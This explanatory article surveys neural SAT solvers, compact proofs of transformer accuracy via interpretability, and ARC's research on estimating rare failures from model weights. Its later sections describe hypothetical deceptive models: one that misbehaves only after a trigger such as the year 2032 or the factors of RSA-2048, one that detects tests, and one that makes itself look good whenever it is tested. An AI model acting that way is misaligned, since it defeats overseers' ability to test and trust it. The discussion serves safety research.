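| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 134.4 s | 322.5 s |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 1.8 s | 13.0 s |
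| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |

Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if one of the methods had solved it. Most of the known solutions came from longer runs of focused Metropolis search, which may slightly favor that method, but the gap is much too large for this bias to explain. The networks fall further behind on very large formulas. Random 4-SAT formulas are usually satisfiable up to about 9.9 clauses per variable. Focused Metropolis search works up to about 9.8, and NeuroSAT up to about 8.1 at most.

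A graph network did slightly better than simulated annealing on small three-coloring problems, but focused Metropolis search solved nearly all of them. On graphs with 1,024 vertices, the search took 0.006 seconds, while the network, which has to be trained anew on every graph, took 61 seconds.

If NeuroSAT works like a variant of WalkSAT, as Shoham and colleagues suggest, a user can run a well-tuned WalkSAT variant instead. A network may be more useful for guiding a conventional solver, where bad guidance can slow the solver but can't produce a wrong answer. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025), a graph network gives the solver a weight and a preferred value for each variable.

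Selsam and colleagues doubted that NeuroSAT's embeddings could guide a solver in this way, because the embeddings may contain little useful information until the network has found a solution. When they trained the same architecture to predict which literals are true in at least one satisfying assignment, it made reasonable predictions within a few rounds. Training the network to predict something else may therefore help a solver more than interpreting NeuroSAT's hidden states better.

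## Proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy

A satisfying assignment decoded from NeuroSAT proves something about one formula, but it gives no guarantee for the next one. Another kind of proof is about the model itself, and shows that it is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Take a model that should return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are two different things to prove:

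- For the input 25, 3, 40, 12, the model answers 40, and 40 is the largest of these numbers.
- The model returns the largest number for at least 95% of all possible inputs.

Three comparisons confirm that 40 is the largest. The second statement covers 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, and proving it without running the model on all of them requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

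Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, split such a proof into two parts. One is a program, C, that computes a number from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy

Running C on a model therefore gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so the length of a proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

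The shortest proof uses a program that always returns 0 as the lower bound. This bound is valid for every model but guarantees nothing. The longest proof runs the model on every input and returns its exact accuracy. Running the model on half the inputs can guarantee at most 50% accuracy, because it might be wrong on all the others. A good explanation of the model should give a better bound for the same amount of computation.

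In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), the program takes the explanation as a separate input and is called a verifier. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but never raise it above the true accuracy.

### How a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers. Each had a single attention layer and no layer of neurons after it. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all inputs. The mechanism has three steps:

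1. Attention gives each number a score that depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.
2. The layer copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.
3. The model answers with the number that has the highest output score.

For the input 38, 39, 40, 12, the number 40 gets about 73% of the attention, 39 gets 21% and 38 gets 6%, so the output score for 40 is normally the highest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

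### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The first shortcut needs little of this explanation. Attention averages what it copies, so two different distracting numbers can't do more harm together than two copies of the worse one. The model is therefore right on 25, 3, 40, 12 if it is right on 25, 25, 40, 12, on 3, 3, 40, 12, and on a few similar inputs. These all have the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other value. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so the paper calls this proof cubic. The program also computes the shared parts of the network once and reuses them.

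Sub-cubic proofs use the fact that the model's attention to a number depends on the number's size. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and give that case the worst features found among them. For example, the case might combine the attention that 30 attracts with the copying errors of 3, although no single number has both. If another number is too close to the largest without being equal to it, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong.

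Different versions of the sub-cubic proof use different approximations. A low-rank version replaces the full matrix of attention scores with its main pattern and a limit on the remaining error. The quadratic version approximates more of the network and avoids some matrix multiplications. The table gives the number of operations and the average accuracy bound for models that find the largest of four or twenty numbers.

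| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Bound, 4 numbers | Operations, 20 numbers | Bound, 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 99.5% (estimated) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2²⁴ | 54.7% |
| Quadratic, except for copying | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2²⁴ | 32.1% |

For inputs of four numbers, running every input takes about four million times as many operations as the cubic proof, and the cubic proof's bound is less than five percentage points lower. For inputs of twenty numbers, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much compute as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

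The shorter proofs are less impressive. The sub-cubic proof for four numbers reduces the number of operations by another factor of 16, but its accuracy bound is 25 percentage points lower. The low-rank version should need fewer operations than the ordinary sub-cubic proof on large enough models, but on these small models it needs at least as many and gives a weaker bound.

A bound's quality depends largely on details that have little to do with the explanation. Suppose two terms in a calculation depend on the same number. A proof that finds the worst case for each term separately may set that number to 3 in one term and 60 in the other, which can't happen in a real input. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one term into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound for four numbers would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

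### Bounds as a test of understanding

The replacement tests for the 2-SAT transformer measured how often its answers changed on a sample of inputs. A compact proof is stricter because it assumes the unexplained parts of the network take their worst possible values. It also rules out the trivial explanation that restates the whole network, which is perfectly accurate but can only serve as a proof by running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

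If bounds measure understanding, a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues tested this with proofs that treat the table of attention scores as rank one, meaning each entry is a row value multiplied by a column value. The real tables are all close to rank one, but some are closer than others. On average, the main pattern was 620 times as strong as the next, with a standard deviation of 130.

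Models whose tables were closer to rank one tended to have tighter bounds. For one type of proof, the fitted bound is about five percentage points higher for a model one standard deviation above the average ratio than for a model one standard deviation below it. The ratio explains 41% of the variation in those bounds, so the relationship is real but fairly loose.

Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses. Proofs that use more of the explanation tend to have lower bounds, because they are shorter and leave out more detail. A bound is therefore a fair test of an explanation only among proofs of similar length.

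### Errors that add up

The main obstacle is error with no known structure. If you add 100 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is usually around 10 in size. But a proof based only on their size has to allow for a total of 100.

In the models that find the largest number, the matrix of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each of the four, and what remained looked like noise. They compared several ways to bound how much this noise could change the difference between two attention scores. The table's last column converts each bound into steps, where one step is the average score difference between neighboring numbers such as 39 and 40.

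| Method | Limit | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three and bound the effect of the fourth | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to make the model attend more to 39 than to 40. But multiplying the matrices takes too many operations for the shortest proofs. With a limit of 97, a proof can't rule out that the error makes the model attend more to 27 than to 40. For the model that the researchers studied most closely, replacing the limit of 5.67 with 97 in the proof lowered the accuracy bound from 63.5% to 29.3%.

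In March 2025, Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that nearly all the work in these proofs goes into error terms rather than the main mechanism. Gross suggested that developers could train the network further to suppress noise that does nothing useful. Other noise comes from components that do useful work elsewhere, so removing it would damage the model. Developers could instead try to rearrange the network so that its components interfere with each other predictably. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, but proving this means checking every pair. If the vectors were chosen by a systematic rule, the proof could take much less computation.

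A third option is to estimate the effect of the noise from samples or from assumptions about its distribution, which gives up the guarantee.

### Addition and permutations

The first proofs did not cover the layers of neurons that most transformers have. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in small transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had found that these networks represent numbers as angles and score each possible answer c by a sum of terms like cos(k(a + b − c)). The sum is largest when c is correct. But nobody had explained how the neurons compute these terms.

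Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes roughly one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's slope has a known maximum, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. Adding these limits bounds the total error for all values of a, b and c at once, and takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

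For the model they examined in detail, the guaranteed limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on k, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove this. The result also bounds the error of only one part of the network, not the model's accuracy.

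Wu and colleagues did prove accuracy bounds. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements and 14,400 pairs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how networks do this task, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines them. Their program works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
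2. Calculate by how much its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one. The idealized network is so symmetrical that a single input is enough.
3. For each pair, limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

Computing the bound took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The bound averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. One of the earlier explanations, which groups the rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network.

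When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not fit the new explanation. In some, a vector that should have been constant varied between neurons, and in others, some of the necessary neurons were missing. The average bound for the 55 networks without these faults was 91.7%. That average is somewhat inflated, because the poor bounds prompted the search for faults. But the networks with a varying vector also had larger weights and fitted their training data less well, which suggests they really were different.

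Interventions had not revealed the problem with the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier paper's interventions on a network that could not work as the explanation claimed, and the results still supported it. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than such results are. A poor bound is only weak evidence against one, since the bound may be poor because of how the researchers turned the explanation into a proof. The coset explanation, for instance, describes some real properties of the networks despite its bound of 0%.

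### Prospects for larger models

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one-layer models on a toy task, and that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. They also could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step. The proofs have a technical gap because they treat the model's calculations as exact, while a computer rounds its results. The work on rearrangements is better evidence that proofs are useful for research, since failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to networks they had not understood.

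Gross told Filan about an attempt to apply the method to language models using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden states of all layers together. The proof would first assume that the crosscoder's features describe the model perfectly, and then bound how much the features affect one another. The project was four weeks old, and Gross expected its bounds to be vacuous. The individual error terms could still be useful, because a large one would point to an interaction that the explanation leaves out.

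Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about large models as companies now deploy them. At most, Gross thinks it is realistic to run the model on every input and merge nearly identical inputs, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalization of a word. Proofs might be possible in high-stakes uses if developers are willing to change the model to fit the explanation better.

### What a guarantee adds to a check

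The baseline that uses only outputs is to estimate the model's accuracy by testing it on a random sample of inputs. According to Gross, running all 16.8 million inputs takes about a minute or a minute and a half, so 100,000 random ones should take about half a second. If the model gets 99.92% of these right, the user can be 95% confident that its accuracy on all inputs is at least 99.9%. The cubic proof guarantees only 95.3%. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of possible inputs, and Gross and colleagues used samples to estimate the accuracy of the models that handle twenty numbers.

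Unlike a sample, a proof is certain, and it identifies groups of inputs on which the model can't fail. The guarantee for those groups still holds if the inputs in use differ from those in training, or if an opponent chooses them. But an opponent could always choose inputs outside those groups. The cubic proof leaves an average of about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the model is wrong on only about 13,000.

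If the user can check every output, even these advantages are small. Comparing the model's answer with the four numbers shows whether that answer is right, while a bound of 95.3% shows only that the check will reject no more than 4.7% of answers to random inputs. That could matter if there is no time to find another answer after a rejection, as in a control system. The user could also skip the check on inputs covered by the proof, but this saves little when checking takes little computation. A bound would be more useful for a model like NeuroSAT, which gives no certificate for its "unsatisfiable" answers, though the bound still would not show whether a particular answer is right.

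Gross told Filan that it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI. A model could write a small program to do a critical task, and the proof could be about that program, as in de Moura's zlib example.

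## Estimating rare failures from the weights instead of by sampling

Compact proofs struggle to compete with sampling when answers are easy to check, because you can just run the model on random inputs, check each answer and count the failures. But sampling reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to analyze the model's weights to estimate how often such failures happen. Unlike a proof, such an estimate guarantees nothing, but it doesn't have to allow for the worst case. Like a guaranteed bound, it matters mainly when answers take effect before anyone checks them, or when a single failure would be a disaster.

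### What a count of failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and you test it on n random ones. The measured failure rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 1% and 10,000 runs, that is 0.1 percentage points, so the result will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. When failures are rare, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures found. Estimating a rate to within about 10% therefore takes around 100 failures, however many runs it takes to find them.

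If the test finds no failures at all, it still gives an upper limit. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 4.7 million runs in total. At a millisecond per run, three million runs take 50 minutes. If each run is an agent working for an hour, they take more than 340 years of computing time.

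### Failures that no sample will find

If a service answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a million, it fails a thousand times a day. To show that failures happen less than once a day, its developer would need three billion runs without a failure. With far fewer runs, the developer would almost always see zero failures, and Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that nobody can tell from a zero count whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

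The 3/n rule also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input shows that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles to 2032, but other details would not match the new dates, and a capable model might detect the test.

Cryptography provides a cleaner example. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. Suppose a model fails only when the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros. Anyone can compute the hash of a given text almost instantly, but with a good hash function, finding a text with such a hash would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, far too many for a tester to find a failure by sampling. Yet someone who can see how the model works can easily estimate the failure rate, which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the hash behaves like random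 bits.

### Three conditions, each met once in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, gives a simple example of how structure can replace samples. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

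Finding this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes roughly three million.

The catastrophe is so rare only because the three conditions are independent. If they always held together, it would happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often. ARC presumes that things are independent until someone points out a reason they are not, and then corrects the estimate.

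A SAT formula shows how such a correction works. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three parts with probability 7/8, so presuming independence gives an estimate of (7/8)⁷, or about 39%, for seven clauses. Suppose someone notices that no assignment breaks two of the clauses at once. Each clause then rules out a separate eighth of the assignments, and the estimate falls to 12.5%. This is exactly right for the seven-clause example with variables a to d, where two of the sixteen assignments satisfy the formula.

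The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that ARC's heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest number came much closer to the true accuracy than the guaranteed bounds did. It was closer because it approximates the error terms instead of using their worst-case values.

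### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that estimates from structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If a network's output has variance V over random inputs, then averaging n runs gives an expected squared error of V/n. The matching sampling principle states that for every network architecture there is an estimator that does as well. Given the weights and a suitable explanation of them, it must meet three requirements:

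- It takes no longer than about n runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most V/n.
- It is mechanistic.

The explanation can't be much larger than the network. It doesn't have to make sense to a person, because only the estimator uses it.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure, without ever assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2¹⁰⁰, because it changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs it tested and keeps 0 for the rest. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator needs before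 it can return 1.

The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because sometimes there is no faster method. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The estimator can then do little better than try the combinations one by one. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure.

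The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network. There must also be a way to find the explanation, and ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

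The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such ideas. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update a hidden state h:

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

W and u are weights, and ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network uses h to compute a score for each position and picks the position with the highest score.

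The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It has ten parameters: two in u, four in W and four for the scores. ARC derived its error rate in five steps:

1. Rescale the neurons so that u = (1, −1). This leaves every answer unchanged.
2. Check the sign of each weight, and whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
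3. Let D be the second position's score minus the first's. Because the network has no constant terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions that meet at the origin. The checks in step 2 imply that in each region D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive.
4. D should be positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is. In four of the regions, it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to show that D always has the right sign.
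5. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁. There, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. D therefore changes sign along a line that is very slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong only for inputs between the two lines.

The slopes of the two lines differ by about 1/2,048, so the angle between them is about 1/4,096 radians. There is one such wedge on each side of the origin, which makes 1/2,048 radians in all. The inputs follow a normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

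(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while estimating the rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1.

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

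The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far. One stores the previous maximum, and the other stores how much the new number exceeds it. If the list starts 2, 5, 3, the pair holds (0, 2), then (2, 3), then (5, 0), and the sums 2, 5 and 5 are the running maximum. The other three neurons compare the latest number with this maximum, but two of them leave one earlier number out of the maximum. If the omitted number was the largest, the maximum drops to the second-largest number. Otherwise it stays the same. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons.

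Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to analyze in the same way, and ARC did not account for the errors in its approximations. So ARC had no estimate of this network's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and it says producing one would be a major research breakthrough. Running this tiny network 10,000 times would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

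### Counting surprise

An estimate can be right by luck, or because it rests on a long list of separate checks that explain very little. ARC measures how much an explanation really explains by a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The unit is the bit. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail counts as one bit, and a match with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048.

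ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, "true" and "false" are treated as equally likely for each of the 256 possible inputs, so each "true" adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to about 106 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. Establishing this takes 23 one-bit checks and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

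The ten-parameter network needs about 40:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights and the sizes of four | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise that remains | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC compares this total with the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC considers the network fully understood. ARC finds it plausible that they match here, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, but it did not measure the selection directly.

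Checking one region at a time would not count as understanding a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with randomly drawn weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU. They estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

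For a single neuron, the average output can be calculated from the weights and the input distribution, without sampling. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent standard normal inputs. The sum 3x + 4y is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would estimate the same number with a standard error of about 0.03.

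Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first two orders are the averages and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more orders takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

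Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of width n and a fixed depth, the method needs about n times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof assumes that the network is wide enough and that its activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, so they tested ReLU networks of width 256 directly. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling, and with four, about 10 to 100 times fewer. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. Sampling also often finishes sooner even when it needs more operations, because ARC has not yet optimized the method's software.

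The gains over sampling are larger for rare events. One test estimated the probability that a four-layer network's output would exceed a threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, the method had a relative error below 30% and used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling would need more than six million runs to reach the same accuracy.

These results depend on the weights being random. In a wide random network, contributions from different neurons have random signs and mostly cancel, so departures from a normal distribution stay small and the method can ignore most of them. Training, however, selects weights whose contributions add up to something useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order terms can then become much more important, and the method would need a way to identify which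 ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as advice, updated after every training step, but has not yet done so.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the last round used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed in October 2026.

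### Rare outputs of small language models

Before turning to random networks, ARC tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained ones. Wu and Hilton gave language models with one, two and four layers strings of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model about four billion times on each type of input to measure the true frequencies, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model.

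Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change in probability. Suppose a model fails only when the first word is "red" and the second is "fox", and each has a probability of 1/1,000, so the failure rate is one in a million. If you instead draw each of these words half the time, a quarter of the runs fail. Each word was 500 times too likely, so each failure counts as 1/500 × 1/500, or 0.000004. A quarter of that is 0.000001, the correct rate. In a real model, nobody knows the dangerous words in advance, so Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target token's score.

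The main white-box method recorded the last hidden state from each of 65,536 runs and split each state into two parts. Assuming the parts were independent, it combined every first part with every second part. This produced over four billion artificial states, and the method counted how many would produce the target token.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The white-box method came next, and a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. In a talk, Hilton calls the two leading methods "black-box" but says the label is somewhat arbitrary. They use gradients, which require the model's weights, so a user who sees only the outputs could not run them as described.

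In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had used the known true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because their score was undefined for an estimate of zero. A real user would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them.

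Parulekar and Liu also introduced a white-box method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many hidden states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's white-box method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method did best because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer.

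White-box estimates can therefore beat refined sampling on trained networks, at least in this setting. But both methods model only the last hidden state and don't explain how the network produced it. The task is also far from practical use, since a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

Sampling has improved too. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who steered a model's hidden states to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unmodified model would give them. Their method needed far fewer samples than simple counting. Jones and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of a limited set of prompts is to produce an unwanted behavior, then use the statistics of extreme values to forecast the risk across many more prompts, without searching for the rarest failures.

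If white-box methods worked, a developer could also use them to train a model to lower its estimated failure rate, even for a failure that nobody has observed. With importance sampling, the same training amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which needs inputs that cause the failure.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025. He argues in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that the presumption of independence will fail on real inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be eight in a trillion. But if the same two prompts have all three, the rate is two in 10,000, or 25 million times as high. The correlation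 comes from the people who write the prompts, so no analysis of the weights alone is guaranteed to reveal it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now accepts that it has to learn such facts from data. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer argues that sampling the inputs is safe because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This argument is less convincing when an attacker or another AI model writes the inputs. Winer also says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

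Matolcsi's second objection concerns triggers that a tester can't produce. A model might behave well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that is very hard to factor. The model could confirm the factors by multiplying them, but any test distribution that developers can construct would give those factors an extremely low probability. Even a perfect estimate would then be too small to influence training. Hilton suggests describing the inputs indirectly, for example as "all texts whose hash starts with many zeros", so that nobody has to produce one. An estimator might be able to analyze such a description, but nobody has built one that can.

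Another dispute is about which facts need explaining. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training data, and there is no deeper reason. Matolcsi worries that a method that accepts such facts without explanation might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which a deceptive model would make true. In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the group no longer exempts facts about computation from explanation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing games. Only facts about the training data may go unexplained, and the simpler they are the better. "The model always behaves well" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as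 the model itself.

This makes the program clearer but also more ambitious, and Matolcsi's biggest worry is that it may not work at all. To Matolcsi, it seems impossible to estimate how often a chatbot would end its reply to ten random words with a particular threat, because a conversation could lead to that threat in so many ways. The later results on random networks don't resolve this criticism, because a chatbot's weights are not random.

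ARC's plan depends on finding the structure that training adds to a network and using it to improve estimates. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

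## Judging reliability on tasks that have no check

The failures in ARC's examples are easy to recognize once they happen. With a business plan or a medical opinion, it can take years to find out that the answer was bad, and sometimes nobody ever does. The user can read the answer, ask the model how confident it is, or ask another model, but has no reliable way to check it. If hidden states could show which of these answers to trust, they would be more useful here than in any domain where answers are easy to check.

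Developers might be able to train a predictor of reliability on tasks that are easy to check, then use it on tasks that aren't. For example, a developer could run a model on thousands of programming problems, use tests to label each answer right or wrong, train a predictor to tell them apart using the model's internals, and then apply it to legal advice. This works only if right and wrong answers differ inside the model in similar ways in both domains. Results from most of the probes in earlier sections don't show whether they do. Di Cicco's probe, for example, reached its AUROC of 0.881 on new problems from the same benchmark as its training data.

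### The hidden-check test

Nobody can score such a predictor on legal advice, but a developer can rehearse the situation with a second domain that does have a check:

1. Choose two domains with checks, A and B, and put B's checks aside.
2. Fit the predictor on A, and choose every setting there, including the layer and the cut-off.
3. Apply the predictor to answers in B without changing anything.
4. Run B's checks and compare the results with the predictor's scores.
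5. Do the same for the best output-only method.

Developers can easily break the second rule by accident. A developer who tries 40 layers and reports the one that works best on B has used B's checks, and a user giving legal advice would have no such checks.

AUROC can also hide a failure because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If a probe trained on Python programs scores every Java program too high by the same amount, its AUROC on Java is unaffected, but a cut-off chosen on Python might accept nearly every Java program.

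### Two models that judge their own programs

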